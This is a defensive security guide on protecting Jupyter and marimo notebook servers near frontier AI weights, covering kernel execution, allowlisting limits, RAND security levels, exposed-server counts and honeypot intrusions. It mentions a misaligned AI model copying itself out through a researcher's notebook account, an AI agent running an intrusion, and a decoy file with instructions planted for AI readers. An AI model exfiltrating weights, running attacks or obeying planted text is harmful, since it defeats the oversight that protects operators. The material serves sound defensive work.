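# Securing Jupyter servers and notebooks near frontier model weights

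## How a notebook runs code, and why approving programs does not control it

Jupyter is a family of open-source programs for writing and running code in a web browser. The user types a few lines into a box called a cell, presses a key and reads the result underneath. The code runs on whichever machine hosts the software, which may be the user's own laptop or a server in a distant data centre. A notebook is a file, with a name ending in .ipynb, that holds the cells, explanatory text and saved results. Jupyter grew out of IPython, an interactive shell for Python, and now also handles R, Julia and other languages. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 2.5 million notebook repositories in September 2018, ten times the number three years earlier.

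Notebooks suit research on AI models because a large model can take many minutes to load, and a notebook lets the researcher load it once and then try many ideas on it. This becomes a security risk when the machine can also read frontier weights, the learned parameters of a leading AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Anyone who can send a cell to such a machine can run any program its user could run. Controlling which programs the machine may start helps much less than a security team might expect, because of how a cell gets from the notebook to the process that runs it.

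### The path of one cell

A notebook uses three programs. The browser shows the page. The Jupyter Server is a web service that passes code from the browser to the kernel and also provides access to files and terminals. The kernel is a long-running process, usually Python, that executes the cells and keeps their variables in memory. Jupyter's *Architecture* calls the server a communication hub because the browser, the notebook file and the kernel can reach one another only through it.

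Suppose the researcher opens a notebook and runs a cell that prints the size of a matrix.

1. The browser loads the page from the Jupyter Server over HTTP, the web's ordinary request-and-reply protocol. It then sends a further HTTP request to start a session, with the notebook's path and the kind of kernel it needs.
2. The server reads a small file, kernel.json, that specifies that kind of kernel, and launches it as a separate process. In Jupyter's *Architecture Diagrams* this takes half a dozen internal components; the result is a fresh Python interpreter with nothing yet to do.
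3. The browser opens a WebSocket to the server, a connection that stays open and carries messages both ways.
4. When the researcher runs the cell, the browser sends a message of type `execute_request` down the WebSocket. Its `code` field holds the text of the cell as a single string.
5. The server passes the message to the kernel over ZeroMQ, a messaging library.
6. The kernel announces that it is busy, executes the string, sends out whatever the code printed, replies with "ok" or an error, and announces that it is idle again.
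7. The server relays all of this up the WebSocket, and the browser draws the output under the cell. When the researcher saves, the browser sends the whole notebook to the server, which writes it to disk.

Jupyter's *WebSocket kernel wire protocols* specifies how the server merges the kernel's five ZeroMQ sockets into one WebSocket. Requests to run code arrive on the shell socket. Shutdown and debugging messages use the control socket so that they need not wait behind a long computation. The kernel broadcasts output to every connected client on the IOPub socket. Running code can prompt the user for input through the stdin socket, and the heartbeat socket confirms that the connection is alive.

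Each message to the kernel carries an HMAC, a keyed digest that uses the SHA-256 hash function by default. The sender computes it from the message and a secret key in the connection file, which also lists the kernel's ports. Under Jupyter's messaging specification, the digest authenticates the message by proving that the sender holds the key. It does not show whether the code in the message is harmless.

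The kernel receives cells and has no link to the notebook file, so the code it runs need not appear in any file. A researcher can run a cell, rewrite it and save only the new version. An inspector who reads the saved notebook may therefore see code that differs considerably from what the kernel executed. The kernel also keeps its variables, so weights that one cell loads remain available to every later cell until someone stops the kernel or the code discards them.

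The kernel can also run on a different machine from the server. Jupyter gateways connect a server to kernels on other hosts, such as the GPU nodes of a cluster. An assessor who examines only the machine that serves the web page may therefore miss the one where the code runs.

### Other ways the server runs code

Cells are the most visible way to run code, but the server can also open a terminal in the browser, which gives the user an ordinary command-line shell on the host without a notebook or kernel.

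Server extensions add features to a Jupyter server, such as new web addresses for it to answer. An extension is a Python module, and its code runs inside the server process because the server calls the module's loading function. Jupyter's guide for extension writers explains how to enable an extension automatically when a user installs it, so a researcher can end up running one without choosing to enable it.

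IPython runs startup files inside the kernel before the first cell. According to its *README_STARTUP*, any .py or .ipy file in a profile's startup directory runs whenever that profile loads, before any other code or files named in the configuration. Anyone who can write to that directory can therefore choose what each later kernel runs first, and the user sees no cell for that code.

Conversion is the way of running code that a reviewer is most likely to miss. Jupyter's nbconvert tool turns notebooks into web pages, LaTeX and other formats, and normally it only rearranges what the file already contains. However, one of its optional steps runs the notebook's code and refreshes the results. If a server has that step configured, asking it to display a notebook in another format also executes the notebook. Jupyter's developers classify conversion as reading but warn that it could involve execution,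 so an account with read-only access may be able to run a notebook's code.

Jupyter's developers write in its security documentation that "the whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution" and that they have no desire to limit what a notebook can do. They advise administrators to treat permission to use a kernel or a terminal as equivalent to having every other permission, since code can do by other means whatever the server's own rules forbid. For example, a user whom the server bars from deleting files can still delete them by running code in a cell.

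### What binary allowlisting checks

Binary allowlisting means letting a machine run only programs whose files an administrator has approved. The machine usually recognises an approved file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes that changes if any byte changes. A digital signature from a trusted publisher can also identify an approved file. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording of NIST, the US standards agency, which asks organisations to deny all software and permit it by exception. NIST allows them to check a program's integrity either before it runs or when the system starts.

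Santa, for example, is an open-source allowlisting tool for macOS. Each time a program file executes, Santa decides whether to allow it and then caches the decision, as its publisher, North Pole Security, explains in *Binary Authorization*. This control stops malware downloaded as a compiled program and copies of Python that an intruder has altered.

Suppose the administrators of a research cluster have approved one build of Python. When a researcher opens a notebook, the Jupyter Server launches that build as a kernel. The allowlisting tool computes the file's hash, finds it on the list and lets it run. Each time the researcher runs a cell, the kernel reads the code as a string from a socket, compiles it in memory and executes it inside the process that is already running. The operating system starts no new program, so the tool has nothing to check.

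One of those cells might plot a training curve, while another might open every weight file that the researcher's account can read and send the contents elsewhere. The tool treats both the same because it checked only the Python interpreter that runs them, which has not changed since. It would check again if a cell launched a separate, unapproved program. But Python can read files and open network connections by itself, so an attacker has little need to launch another program to copy weights.

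Some tools check more than compiled programs, and NIST's guidance includes scripts and shared libraries among the things an organisation may want to authorise. Santa checks only compiled programs. In *Known limitations*, updated in May 2026, North Pole Security reports deciding that the benefit of managing scripts did not justify the administrative work. Santa also doesn't check the libraries that a running program loads, which scientific Python relies on heavily. Even a tool that checked scripts and libraries would not check notebook cells, because it checks files and a cell is not a file.

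The Linux documentation page *Executability check* describes a mechanism that goes further. Before running a script, an interpreter can check with Linux whether the system's policy would let that file execute. Administrators can set two flags. One requires interpreters to refuse any file that fails the check, and the other requires them to refuse interactive commands. With only the file flag set, notebook cells still run, because a cell is an interactive command. With the interactive flag set, an interpreter that complied could not run any cells. The page suggests that flag for services with no interactive user, and notes that arbitrary interactive commands "would be much more difficult to check". Both flags work only with interpreters written to enforce them.

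Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard sets aside Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights, and allows only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed to run there. Approving code can work in these enclaves because the standard prohibits interactive coding environments, including notebooks. Unreviewed experiments run elsewhere on the same closed network, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges.

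### Why research code reads the weights

The simplest way to protect model weights from the risks of notebooks is to keep the two apart, which is possible for much research. RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to all its weights. For example, someone who wants a model's answers can send text to a service and get text back.

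Other work needs direct access to the weights. Training changes them, as does fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers, can involve inspecting and altering individual weights to see what happens. Thiergart and colleagues list all of these, along with ordinary inference (running the model), among the systems that require direct access. Interpretability researchers want to look at a result, form a guess and test it within the minute, but under the draft standard's enclave rules each test would have to wait for review and signing.

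Stolen weights are valuable because they embody the computing power, data and technique that went into training. In 2024, RAND cited costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, according to RAND, a thief needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The owner's restrictions and monitoring do not come with the copy. The defender's one natural advantage is that frontier weights run to terabytes and take time to move.

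### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report is the usual reference for judging how well an organisation protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed some thirty experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a system can withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the level below.

| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop | Some measures RAND adds at this level |
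|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers making untargeted attempts | Access control and an access log for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights only on servers; a log of every sensitive interaction |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Strict application allowlisting; limits on output rate, enforced in hardware |
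| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels because RAND requires only that one "could plausibly" make the claim, and in 2024 it judged the level out of reach. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels are more useful as shared terms for discussing security than as proof that a system is secure.

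For notebooks, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. RAND's SL3 rules bar even authorised users from reading weights directly, unless their code runs on a machine that limits output or has no outside connections. RAND says popular debugging and interpretability software fails these conditions because it gives full access to the weights. An ordinary kernel with the weight files mounted and an open network would fail for the same reason, however strong its login. RAND requires allowlisting only at SL4, on top of those restrictions.

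Two documents from 2026 extend the scheme. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, covers the parts of SL5 that take years to prepare and aims to make the level attainable by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-level framework to the techniques and design choices that improve AI systems. This knowledge is scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and research notebooks are likely to contain it. Someone can learn some of it from a glance at a screen. Controls that rely on the large size of the weights do not protect a few pages of code.

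### Three situations that need different controls

An attacker who wants weights through Jupyter tries to run code in a kernel that can read them. The attacker may be a stranger, someone who wrote a file that another person opens, or someone who already has an account. These cases need different defences, and a team that is well defended against one can be vulnerable to another.

An attacker with no account may find a Jupyter Server that answers requests from outside. Either the network should have blocked the attacker's requests or the server should have refused them. By default, the server requires a token, a secret string, before it accepts anything, but a user can turn that off. An attacker who gets in can use the approved Python already there to run code as the server's user.

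A researcher may receive a hostile notebook from a collaborator or download one from the web, and the login check doesn't help because the researcher opens the file while logged in. Saved output in a notebook can contain JavaScript, which the browser could run with the researcher's access. Jupyter's rule is that no code should execute merely because a user opened a notebook that someone else wrote. The server applies this rule with trust signatures, which are keyed digests that identify output the user produced or accepted. This protection ends when the researcher runs the cells, because Jupyter then treats the code as trusted and lets it do anything the researcher could.

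The hardest case is a person with legitimate access who sets out to copy the weights, or an outsider who has stolen that person's credentials and looks the same to every system. RAND excludes insiders from the threats that SL2 covers and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It treats the two cases together at SL3, because measures against a dishonest employee also hinder an impostor. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised AI model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider, which would include an AI agent that does so by running cells under a researcher's account. In all these cases the token is valid, the notebook is the user's own and the interpreter's hash matches. The remaining defences are those that do not depend on the user's honesty, such as keeping the weights where the kernel cannot read them, or an egress limit, which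 caps the data that can leave in a given time.

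## Find the notebook servers that others can reach

An outsider who wants to run code on a research cluster first needs a notebook server they can reach. Researchers can start one with a single command and stop it an hour later without telling anyone, so a security team can easily lose track of how many exist. The team has to find the servers and learn who can connect to each before it can assess any other control.

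### How a private server becomes reachable

A server program listens on one or more network addresses, which determine who can connect to it. Jupyter Server listens by default on 127.0.0.1, port 8888. Every computer uses 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself, so only programs on the same machine can connect.

The simplest way to open a server to other machines is to change its listening address. A researcher who wants to open notebooks from a laptop can make the server listen on all the machine's addresses with one line in a configuration file or one command-line option. Jupyter documents the setting for people who want remote access to their own machine, and tells them to set up a password and encryption first. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments*, by the company's red team, describes users who change the setting on purpose and accidentally expose the server to strangers.

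Containers often lead to the same result. A container packages a program with its libraries and isolates it from the rest of the machine, usually with its own network address. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so a server there has to listen on more than that address for anyone outside to use it. Jupyter's example command for Docker, a popular container tool, makes the server do this. The user then publishes a port, which makes Docker add a rule to the host's firewall and pass traffic from the host into the container. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that publishing a port is "insecure by default" because the port opens to the outside world as well as to the host. Putting 127.0.0.1 in front of the port number limits access to the host. The command works just as well for the researcher without that prefix, so nothing prompts anyone to add it.

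Tunnels, which carry traffic from a port on one machine to a port on another, are harder to spot. With an SSH tunnel, a researcher reaches the notebook through an encrypted login to the remote machine. This is a good arrangement because the server can keep listening only on 127.0.0.1. With some commercial tunnel services, a small program on the notebook's machine connects out to the provider, which relays whatever arrives at a public web address. Those requests reach the server from its own machine, so an administrator who checks the listening address sees 127.0.0.1 and may wrongly conclude that the server is private.

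Setting an empty token removes the server's login, though it doesn't make the server reachable. Jupyter advises against this unless something else controls access. A team might do it because users already go through a company login page, but anyone who can connect directly to the server's port can skip that page and use the server without logging in.

### What the public counts measure

Several companies scan the whole internet and publish counts of the systems that answer. One of them, Bitsight, assesses organisations' security from outside and lists its results by product. JupyterHub is a multi-user service that logs people in and starts a separate Jupyter Server for each. Bitsight's 2026 figures for it include 3,724 systems in the United States, 800 in Ireland and 709 in Germany. The US systems are 42.54% of the total, so Bitsight observed about 8,750 worldwide. For JupyterLab, Jupyter's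 browser interface for notebooks, files and terminals, Bitsight lists 50 systems in the United States, which is 68.49% of a world total of about 73.

The JupyterHub figure includes many systems that their owners meant to be public. A university that teaches with JupyterHub may want students to log in from home, and education accounts for about a fifth of the systems that Bitsight could assign to an industry. Technology accounts for nearly three-quarters, but Bitsight cautions that service providers are over-represented because they own the addresses their customers use. A research group's server on a rented cloud machine may appear under the cloud company's name, so a security team that searches this kind of data for its own organisation can miss it.

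The figure of 73 for JupyterLab is probably an undercount, because the program is hard to recognise from outside. A server that asks for a token shows a scanner a login page, and the scanner may be unable to tell which interface is behind it. The figure is therefore not good evidence that almost nobody exposes JupyterLab.

Neither count shows how many of these systems let strangers in, and that number can be much smaller. For example, ThaiCERT's *Publicly Exposed MongoDB Databases at Risk of Data Deletion and Ransom Extortion* (2026) summarises work by the security firm Flare, which found more than 208,500 MongoDB database servers reachable from the internet, of which about 3,100 (roughly 1.5%) had no protection. Attackers had already deleted the data on nearly half of the unprotected servers and left ransom notes. The unprotected share could be higher or lower for notebooks, but the MongoDB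 case suggests that strangers do find unprotected servers.

A login helps only if the software enforces it, so reachable systems that require a password matter too. Bitsight matched 4,507 of its JupyterHub observations, about half, to one flaw published in 2026, and 460 to a flaw from 2021. Because such matches usually rely on the version number, they are better evidence of how slowly administrators update than of how many systems an attacker could enter.

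Censys (2026), another scanning company, counted more than 294,000 internet addresses that expose at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. It gives no separate figure for Jupyter, so the increase may not reflect a rise in exposed notebooks. Internet-wide scans also can't detect servers behind a company firewall, where a frontier developer would normally keep its most important ones.

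### From mining to denial of service, 2023 to 2025

Most public knowledge of attacks on notebooks comes from honeypots, decoy machines that investigators expose to record what attackers do. In October 2023, *Qubitstrike* (Bill, 2023) described a campaign that Cado Security Labs caught with a Jupyter honeypot.

The attacker connected from an address in Tunisia and opened a shell with Jupyter's terminal feature. The commands came over 195 seconds, which suggested to Bill that a person was typing them, probably someone who had found the server through a search engine for internet-connected machines. The attacker checked the processor, tried to get administrator rights and looked through the files, then downloaded a script. The script installed a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero and a rootkit, which is software that hides processes from the machine's administrators. It also added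 the attacker's SSH key, emptied system logs and tried to spread to machines that the host had connected to before.

Besides mining, the attacker wanted credentials. The script searched the disk for files with credentials for Amazon's and Google's cloud services, among others, and sent them to the attacker over the messaging service Telegram. Cado had left on the machine a fake Amazon key that raises an alert when anyone uses it. The alert came soon after the theft, so the attacker evidently meant to move from the notebook into the owner's cloud account.

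In 2024 a different attacker wanted to use the victim's network connection. Aqua's *Panamorfi* reports that the attacker got into an exposed Jupyter honeypot run by the security company and downloaded an archive containing two Java programs. Only one antivirus product flagged each program when Aqua looked them up on VirusTotal, which checks files against many such products. The first program connected to a channel on the chat service Discord, through which the attacker gave orders. The second flooded a chosen target with connection requests to use up its resources and deny service to its real users. Aqua had seen the campaign spread only through misconfigured Jupyter notebooks. Singapore's cyber security agency, CSA, described the campaign as still under way in an alert dated 6 August, *Ongoing “Panamorfi” Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Campaign Targeting Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks*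 (2024).

Cado Security's *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* describes another mining campaign, which Cado's decoys recorded in 2025. The attacker again came in through a misconfigured Jupyter server. The first commands tried to fetch a Windows installer and, if that failed, a Linux script. Both led to a small loader that downloaded an encrypted file from a public code-hosting site, decrypted it and ran the miner inside. It could mine nine cryptocurrencies, and on Linux the script scheduled the miner to start again at regular intervals. The same attacker also had a parallel set of files for web servers that run PHP, which suggests that notebooks were one of several kinds of open machine the attacker targeted.

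Allowlisting would have hindered all three payloads, because each needed a new program to run on the victim's machine. Aqua showed this on its own decoy by blocking any executable not in the container's original image, and the Java program never started. But an attacker who wants only credentials can leave out the miner, because stealing credentials needs no new program.

### Marimo and the missing login check

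The 2026 attacks on marimo followed that course. Marimo is an open-source Python notebook that its developers offer as a modern alternative to Jupyter. It has its own server, so a flaw in one does not imply a flaw in the other. But it does the same job in the same research groups, and like Jupyter it can open a terminal in the browser.

The browser reaches the terminal through a WebSocket, a lasting connection that Jupyter also uses for kernels. Marimo accepts WebSocket connections at several addresses, called endpoints. According to *CVE-2026-39987 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the terminal endpoint checked only marimo's running mode and whether the platform supported terminals, while the other endpoints also checked the user's login. Anyone who could connect to the terminal endpoint got a full command-line shell with the rights of the marimo process. Endor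 Labs' *Root in one request* adds that the flaw bypassed the access token on servers that had one, and that the process commonly runs as root, the administrator account, in default Docker images. The flaw affected versions up to 0.20.4, and the developers fixed it in 0.23.0.

The marimo advisory came out on 8 April 2026 at 21:50 UTC. The cloud security company Sysdig set up decoys running vulnerable versions within hours, and the first attacker got in at 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes after publication. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes what followed. The attacker confirmed that commands ran, disconnected, came back two minutes later to look around by hand, and at 07:43 opened a third session to collect credentials. That session lasted under three minutes. The attacker took a file of fake Amazon keys, then looked for SSH keys. The attacker installed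 nothing that allowlisting could have blocked.

Sysdig measured the 9 hours and 41 minutes on its own decoys, so someone may have exploited a real server sooner. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time, but Endor Labs says the advisory itself contained a complete demonstration. Either way, the advisory gave an attacker enough information to exploit the flaw. Another 125 addresses probed the decoys in the first twelve hours, but only one attacker used the flaw.

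More attackers arrived within days. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, counted 662 exploit events (single recorded actions) on Sysdig's decoys between 11 and 14 April, from 11 internet addresses by his main count and 12 by his timeline. One operator produced 195 of them in a little over three hours. That operator tried more than fifteen ways to make the machine open an outbound connection, failed each time, and then used a database password found in the notebook's settings to log in to a PostgreSQL database. Another took a password from the same place and copied the contents of a second data store. A third tried to install a backdoor that was named after a legitimate AI tool and hosted on Hugging Face, where many researchers download models.

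On 10 May Sysdig recorded its first intrusion in which an AI agent chose the commands. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker entered through the marimo flaw, took cloud credentials, and used them to retrieve an SSH key from Amazon's secrets store. The attacker used that key to log in to a bastion host, a gateway machine that administrators log in to before they reach internal systems. From there the agent copied an internal database in under two minutes. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the timestamps span 69 minutes. He infers that an agent was involved partly because a planning note in Chinese appeared among the commands, and partly because the attacker tried to copy a table that nothing on the machine had suggested was there.

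A person followed much the same path faster in a case that Sysdig published on 11 September. According to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026), the attacker opened a new connection to the notebook at 18:57:22, used the stolen Amazon key four seconds later, and logged in to the bastion host at 18:57:30. Those eight seconds cover only the replay of an attack that was already prepared. The attacker had first connected at 12:52 and, according to Mascellino's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (2026), spent about four hours writing and debugging eight scripts on the compromised machine. A defender watching the notebook would have had six hours to notice the attack, while one watching only the bastion host would have had no warning.

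This machine was also a decoy. Sysdig had planted a file on it with an instruction for any AI model reading it to repeat a hidden marker. All the AI-driven attackers that Sysdig had profiled exploiting the flaw repeated the marker, but this operator read the file twice and never did.

### Patching deadlines that arrive too late

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, and sets deadlines for federal agencies to deal with them. The dates for marimo are below.

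| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Marimo's developers publish the advisory | – |
| 9 April | First attack on Sysdig's decoys | 9 hours 41 minutes |
| 11–14 April | 662 exploit events on the decoys | 3 to 6 days |
| 23 April | The flaw enters the US catalogue | 15 days |
| 7 May | Deadline for federal agencies | 29 days |
| 10 May | AI agent reaches an internal database | 32 days |

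An agency that met the deadline on its last day would have left a reachable server unpatched for four weeks after the first attack. Two weeks may be soon enough to patch a notebook server that only a few colleagues can reach. But a server that strangers can reach would need to be patched within hours, and few organisations can test and install an update overnight on machines that belong to dozens of researchers.

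They can cut off access overnight. Sysdig advised anyone who could not upgrade to block the terminal endpoint or turn the terminal off. On a Jupyter cluster, blocking access at the network also disrupts researchers less than updating the server, which normally requires a restart. A restart usually ends the kernels, along with any model loaded in them. If the team blocks the port, the browser disconnects but the kernels keep running, and researchers can reconnect through an SSH tunnel. The team should therefore block first and patch afterwards, at a time researchers can plan for.

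This depends on knowing about the flaw and knowing where the software runs. When Sysdig wrote its first report, the flaw did not yet have a number in CVE, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so a scanner that works from CVE numbers would have missed it. Someone needs to follow each notebook project's advisories directly. Marimo's relative obscurity did not delay attackers. It had only about 20,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, against more than 145,000 for a better-known AI tool that attackers exploited earlier.

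### What decoys cannot show

Honeypots attract people who search the internet for any open machine, so they are useful for measuring how fast those attackers move. They are much less useful for studying the attacker who matters most for frontier weights, who picks one company, studies its staff and avoids machines that look abandoned. This attacker may also know how to spot a decoy. The attacker in Bill's account seems to have recognised the fake Amazon key after a single use.

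Decoys are also on the open internet, whereas a research cluster is normally behind a firewall. An intruder in a cluster may start from a stolen laptop or a colleague's account and reach notebook servers that no outside scan has listed. None of the campaigns above shows how often this happens. The attackers could take only what the investigators had put on the decoys, which was mostly fake credentials. The decoys held no weights, so it isn't reassuring that none were stolen.

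No public case shows anyone stealing frontier weights through a notebook. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) lists the exposure of expensively trained models only as a risk that notebooks may create. The lack of a public case is weak evidence of safety, since a careful thief would leave few traces and a company that found some would have reasons to keep quiet. The marimo intrusions show the middle steps of a plausible route to the weights. The attackers used a notebook to get a stored credential, then used the credential to reach machines that the notebook could not access. On a research cluster, such a credential might give access to the storage system that holds the weights.

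### Taking the inventory

An inventory needs three checks, because each misses servers that another finds.

The first is a scan from outside. Someone on an unrelated network probes every address the organisation owns, including those on rented cloud machines, and notes what answers. Scanning only port 8888 is not enough, because Jupyter's own instructions for a public server use port 9999 as their example. For each server found, the tester should record the software, its version, its owner and whether it refuses a request without credentials. The marimo flaw shows that a login form on the front page doesn't prove every connection is protected, so the tester has to try the terminal and kernel connections separately.

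Running the same scan from inside the network shows what a dishonest colleague or someone with a stolen laptop could reach. It should start from several places, such as the office network, a researcher's own container and a GPU node, because internal firewalls may treat them differently. The scan should include unpublished container ports. On Linux, Docker versions before 28.0.0 could in some configurations leave these reachable from the local network, as Docker acknowledged when it changed the behaviour. The scan should also cover kernel ports, which Jupyter chooses at random between 49152 and 65535. On an ordinary server, only programs on the same machine should be able to connect to them. If one answers across the network, the team should find out whether a gateway needs it to.

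The last check runs on the machines themselves and is the only one of the three likely to find tunnels. An administrator lists the running processes on every host, with the addresses they listen on and the options that started them, and looks for notebook servers, published containers and tunnel programs. The list has to cover marimo and similar tools, because Sysdig found that research teams frequently deploy them outside the standard security review, sometimes with broad cloud credentials.

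Jupyter has a command that lists the current user's running servers with their addresses and folders. To audit a whole machine, an administrator must run it for each account. The output includes each server's token, so collecting the results in one place without removing the tokens creates a file of working passwords. If an entry shows no token, the server may have a password or no login at all, and the administrator has to check its settings to find out which.

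Those settings can be in several places. If Jupyter finds a password in both its .json and its .py configuration files, the .json file takes precedence, so an auditor who reads only the .py file may be checking a value that has no effect. An option set on the command line may appear in neither file, so the auditor also needs to check the running process.

The three checks have to run often. A quarterly scan can miss a new server for up to three months, and when the next advisory appears, the team will have only hours to work out who runs the affected software. On a cluster with a job scheduler, the scheduler can record each notebook server as it starts, so the scans are needed mainly to find servers started outside the scheduler.

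### Auditing settings with jupysec

NVIDIA's red team built jupysec, a free tool for checking Jupyter's settings. It compares an environment with almost 100 rules based on weaknesses and signs of intrusion the team had identified. An administrator can run it as a script, and a researcher can install it as a JupyterLab extension, which adds a security report to the launcher page. When the researcher opens the report, the server checks that the user is logged in, applies the rules and returns the findings.

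Each finding gives the category of problem, the file and line responsible, why it is a risk, and a suggested fix. The risks NVIDIA describes include a server that accepts connections from other machines and a disabled check against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a hostile web page makes the user's browser send commands to the server.

False positives are unavoidable with this method. In NVIDIA's own example, jupysec flags an IPython startup file that might connect the researcher to remote storage each morning or might send the researcher's data to an attacker. The tool can't tell which, so a person has to read the file. Jupysec also doesn't fix what it finds, because NVIDIA expects that automatic changes would almost certainly break something in the environment. If a security team sends raw findings to researchers, the researchers will soon ignore them. It works better for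 the team to review the first batch itself, agree which startup files are legitimate, and pass on only the remaining findings.

The tool keeps no record between runs, so the team must save each report to see what has changed. NVIDIA's announcement dates from early 2023, so an administrator should check that someone has updated the rules since then before relying on them. The extension runs inside the server it examines, so an intruder who controls that server could falsify the result. If a machine is already under suspicion, the administrator should copy its configuration files elsewhere and run the script on the copies.

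## Control who can send code to a kernel

Once a team has a list of its notebook servers, it has to decide who may use each one and make the server enforce that decision. By default, a Jupyter Server relies on a single secret token, which suits one researcher on a laptop. When several people share the server, the team can't tell from the token who ran what, and it can't give a colleague only partial access.

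### How the default token works

A Jupyter Server that has no password makes a new token each time it starts. In Debian's package of version 2.15.0, the login code in *identity.py* takes 24 random bytes from the operating system and writes them as 48 hexadecimal characters. There are about 6 × 10^57 possible tokens, so an attacker can't guess one and has to find it somewhere. An administrator can instead supply a token through an environment variable or a file, and its strength then depends on what the administrator chose.

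Jupyter accepts the token in three places. A program usually puts it in the request's Authorization header. A person can open a link that contains the token or paste the token into the login form. After the first login, the server sets a cookie, which the browser stores and sends with every later request. The user doesn't need the token again unless they change browsers, clear their cookies or start a server on another port. The server signs the cookie with a secret key, so nobody can forge one without that key. But anyone who copies a valid cookie from the browser can use the server without the token.

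The token leaks mostly because Jupyter makes it easy to copy. It can be part of the server's address, which browsers keep in their history and proxies may write to logs. A researcher who pastes a link into a chat may send the token with it. The server also prints links containing the token in the terminal when it starts, and the command that lists running servers prints them too. On a cluster, the job scheduler often saves terminal output to a file that colleagues may be able to read.

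A password avoids some of these leaks because the server stores only a hash of it and, by default, doesn't generate a token when a password is set. However, the login form can let someone who has the token set a new password, so a thief with a leaked token could keep access after the token changes. Setting `allow_password_change` to `False` prevents this.

### Why a shared token names no person

A valid token proves only that the sender has the token. In Debian's copy of the code, the server looks for a cookie containing an identity and, if it finds none, creates a random user named "Anonymous" followed by the name of a moon. A password login creates the same kind of user.

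Two researchers who share a token therefore appear as two unrelated users, and so does one researcher using two browsers. A script that sends the token but doesn't keep cookies appears as a new user with every request. The 2.18.0 entry in Jupyter Server's *Changelog* lists a feature that lets users update their own identity details, so a readable name doesn't prove who someone is either.

If a team shares one token, it can't withdraw one person's access without changing the token for everyone. After an incident, the server's logs may show that someone with the token opened a terminal at 02:00, but not which of six colleagues it was, or whether it was any of them.

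### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication identifies who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that person may make it. Since version 2.0, Jupyter Server has handled them in separate components that an administrator can replace. The IdentityProvider examines the request and returns a user, or nothing if it can't identify one. The Authorizer receives that user, an action and the type of resource, and returns whether the action is allowed. If it isn't, the server refuses the request with "403 Forbidden".

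Every request falls under one of three actions. Requests that only fetch something count as "read". Requests that create, change or delete something count as "write". Opening a WebSocket to a kernel or terminal counts as "execute".

By default, the server's Authorizer allows every request, so any user who gets past the login can run code, delete files and shut the server down. To change this, an administrator has to write an Authorizer, usually a short Python class, and name it in the server's configuration. The administrator also needs an IdentityProvider that returns real names, because a rule about a particular person can't work if the server assigns that person a different anonymous identity each time.

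### A reviewer with read access

Suppose a researcher wants a colleague to review an experiment without changing it. The administrator writes an Authorizer that allows this reviewer only "read" actions. The table shows what the reviewer can do, and what changes if the administrator later adds "execute" so the reviewer can rerun a plot.

| Resource | With "read" | With "execute" added |
|---|---|---|
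| Files | Open and download them | Also change or delete them, through code |
| Kernels | See which are running and whether they are busy | Send code to a running kernel and receive its output |
| Terminals | See which are open and when someone last used them | Type commands into an open terminal |

A reviewer with only "read" permission can open the saved notebook but can't watch it run, because live output travels over the kernel's WebSocket, which requires "execute". Most reviews need only the saved results. If the researcher wants live discussion, sharing a screen is safer than granting "execute".

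A reviewer with permission to read files can download any file the server offers, including a weight file in the same folder tree, because the server's rule covers all files as one type. The administrator can prevent this by writing an Authorizer that also checks the path in each request, or by keeping the review material on a server that offers no other files. Folder boundaries also depend on the server enforcing them. Until version 2.18.0, a flaw (CVE-2026-35397) let a logged-in user reach neighbouring folders whose names began with the name of a permitted folder. Debian's summary gives the example of someone with the folder "user1" reaching the folders of user10 to user19.

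Adding "execute" removes almost every limit, because the reviewer can now send cells to the researcher's running kernel, where they run with the researcher's rights. If the kernel has a model in memory, those cells can read the weights. This is why Jupyter's developers advise treating "execute" as equivalent to nearly every other permission.

A reviewer with "write" permission can also get code to run by changing a script or notebook that the researcher will run the next day. An administrator who wants to prevent a colleague from running code should therefore withhold both "write" and "execute", and should also refuse notebook conversion if the server executes notebooks when it converts them.

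### A cookie that outlived the password

Two flaws published in 2026 show how a server can have a login and still admit the wrong person.

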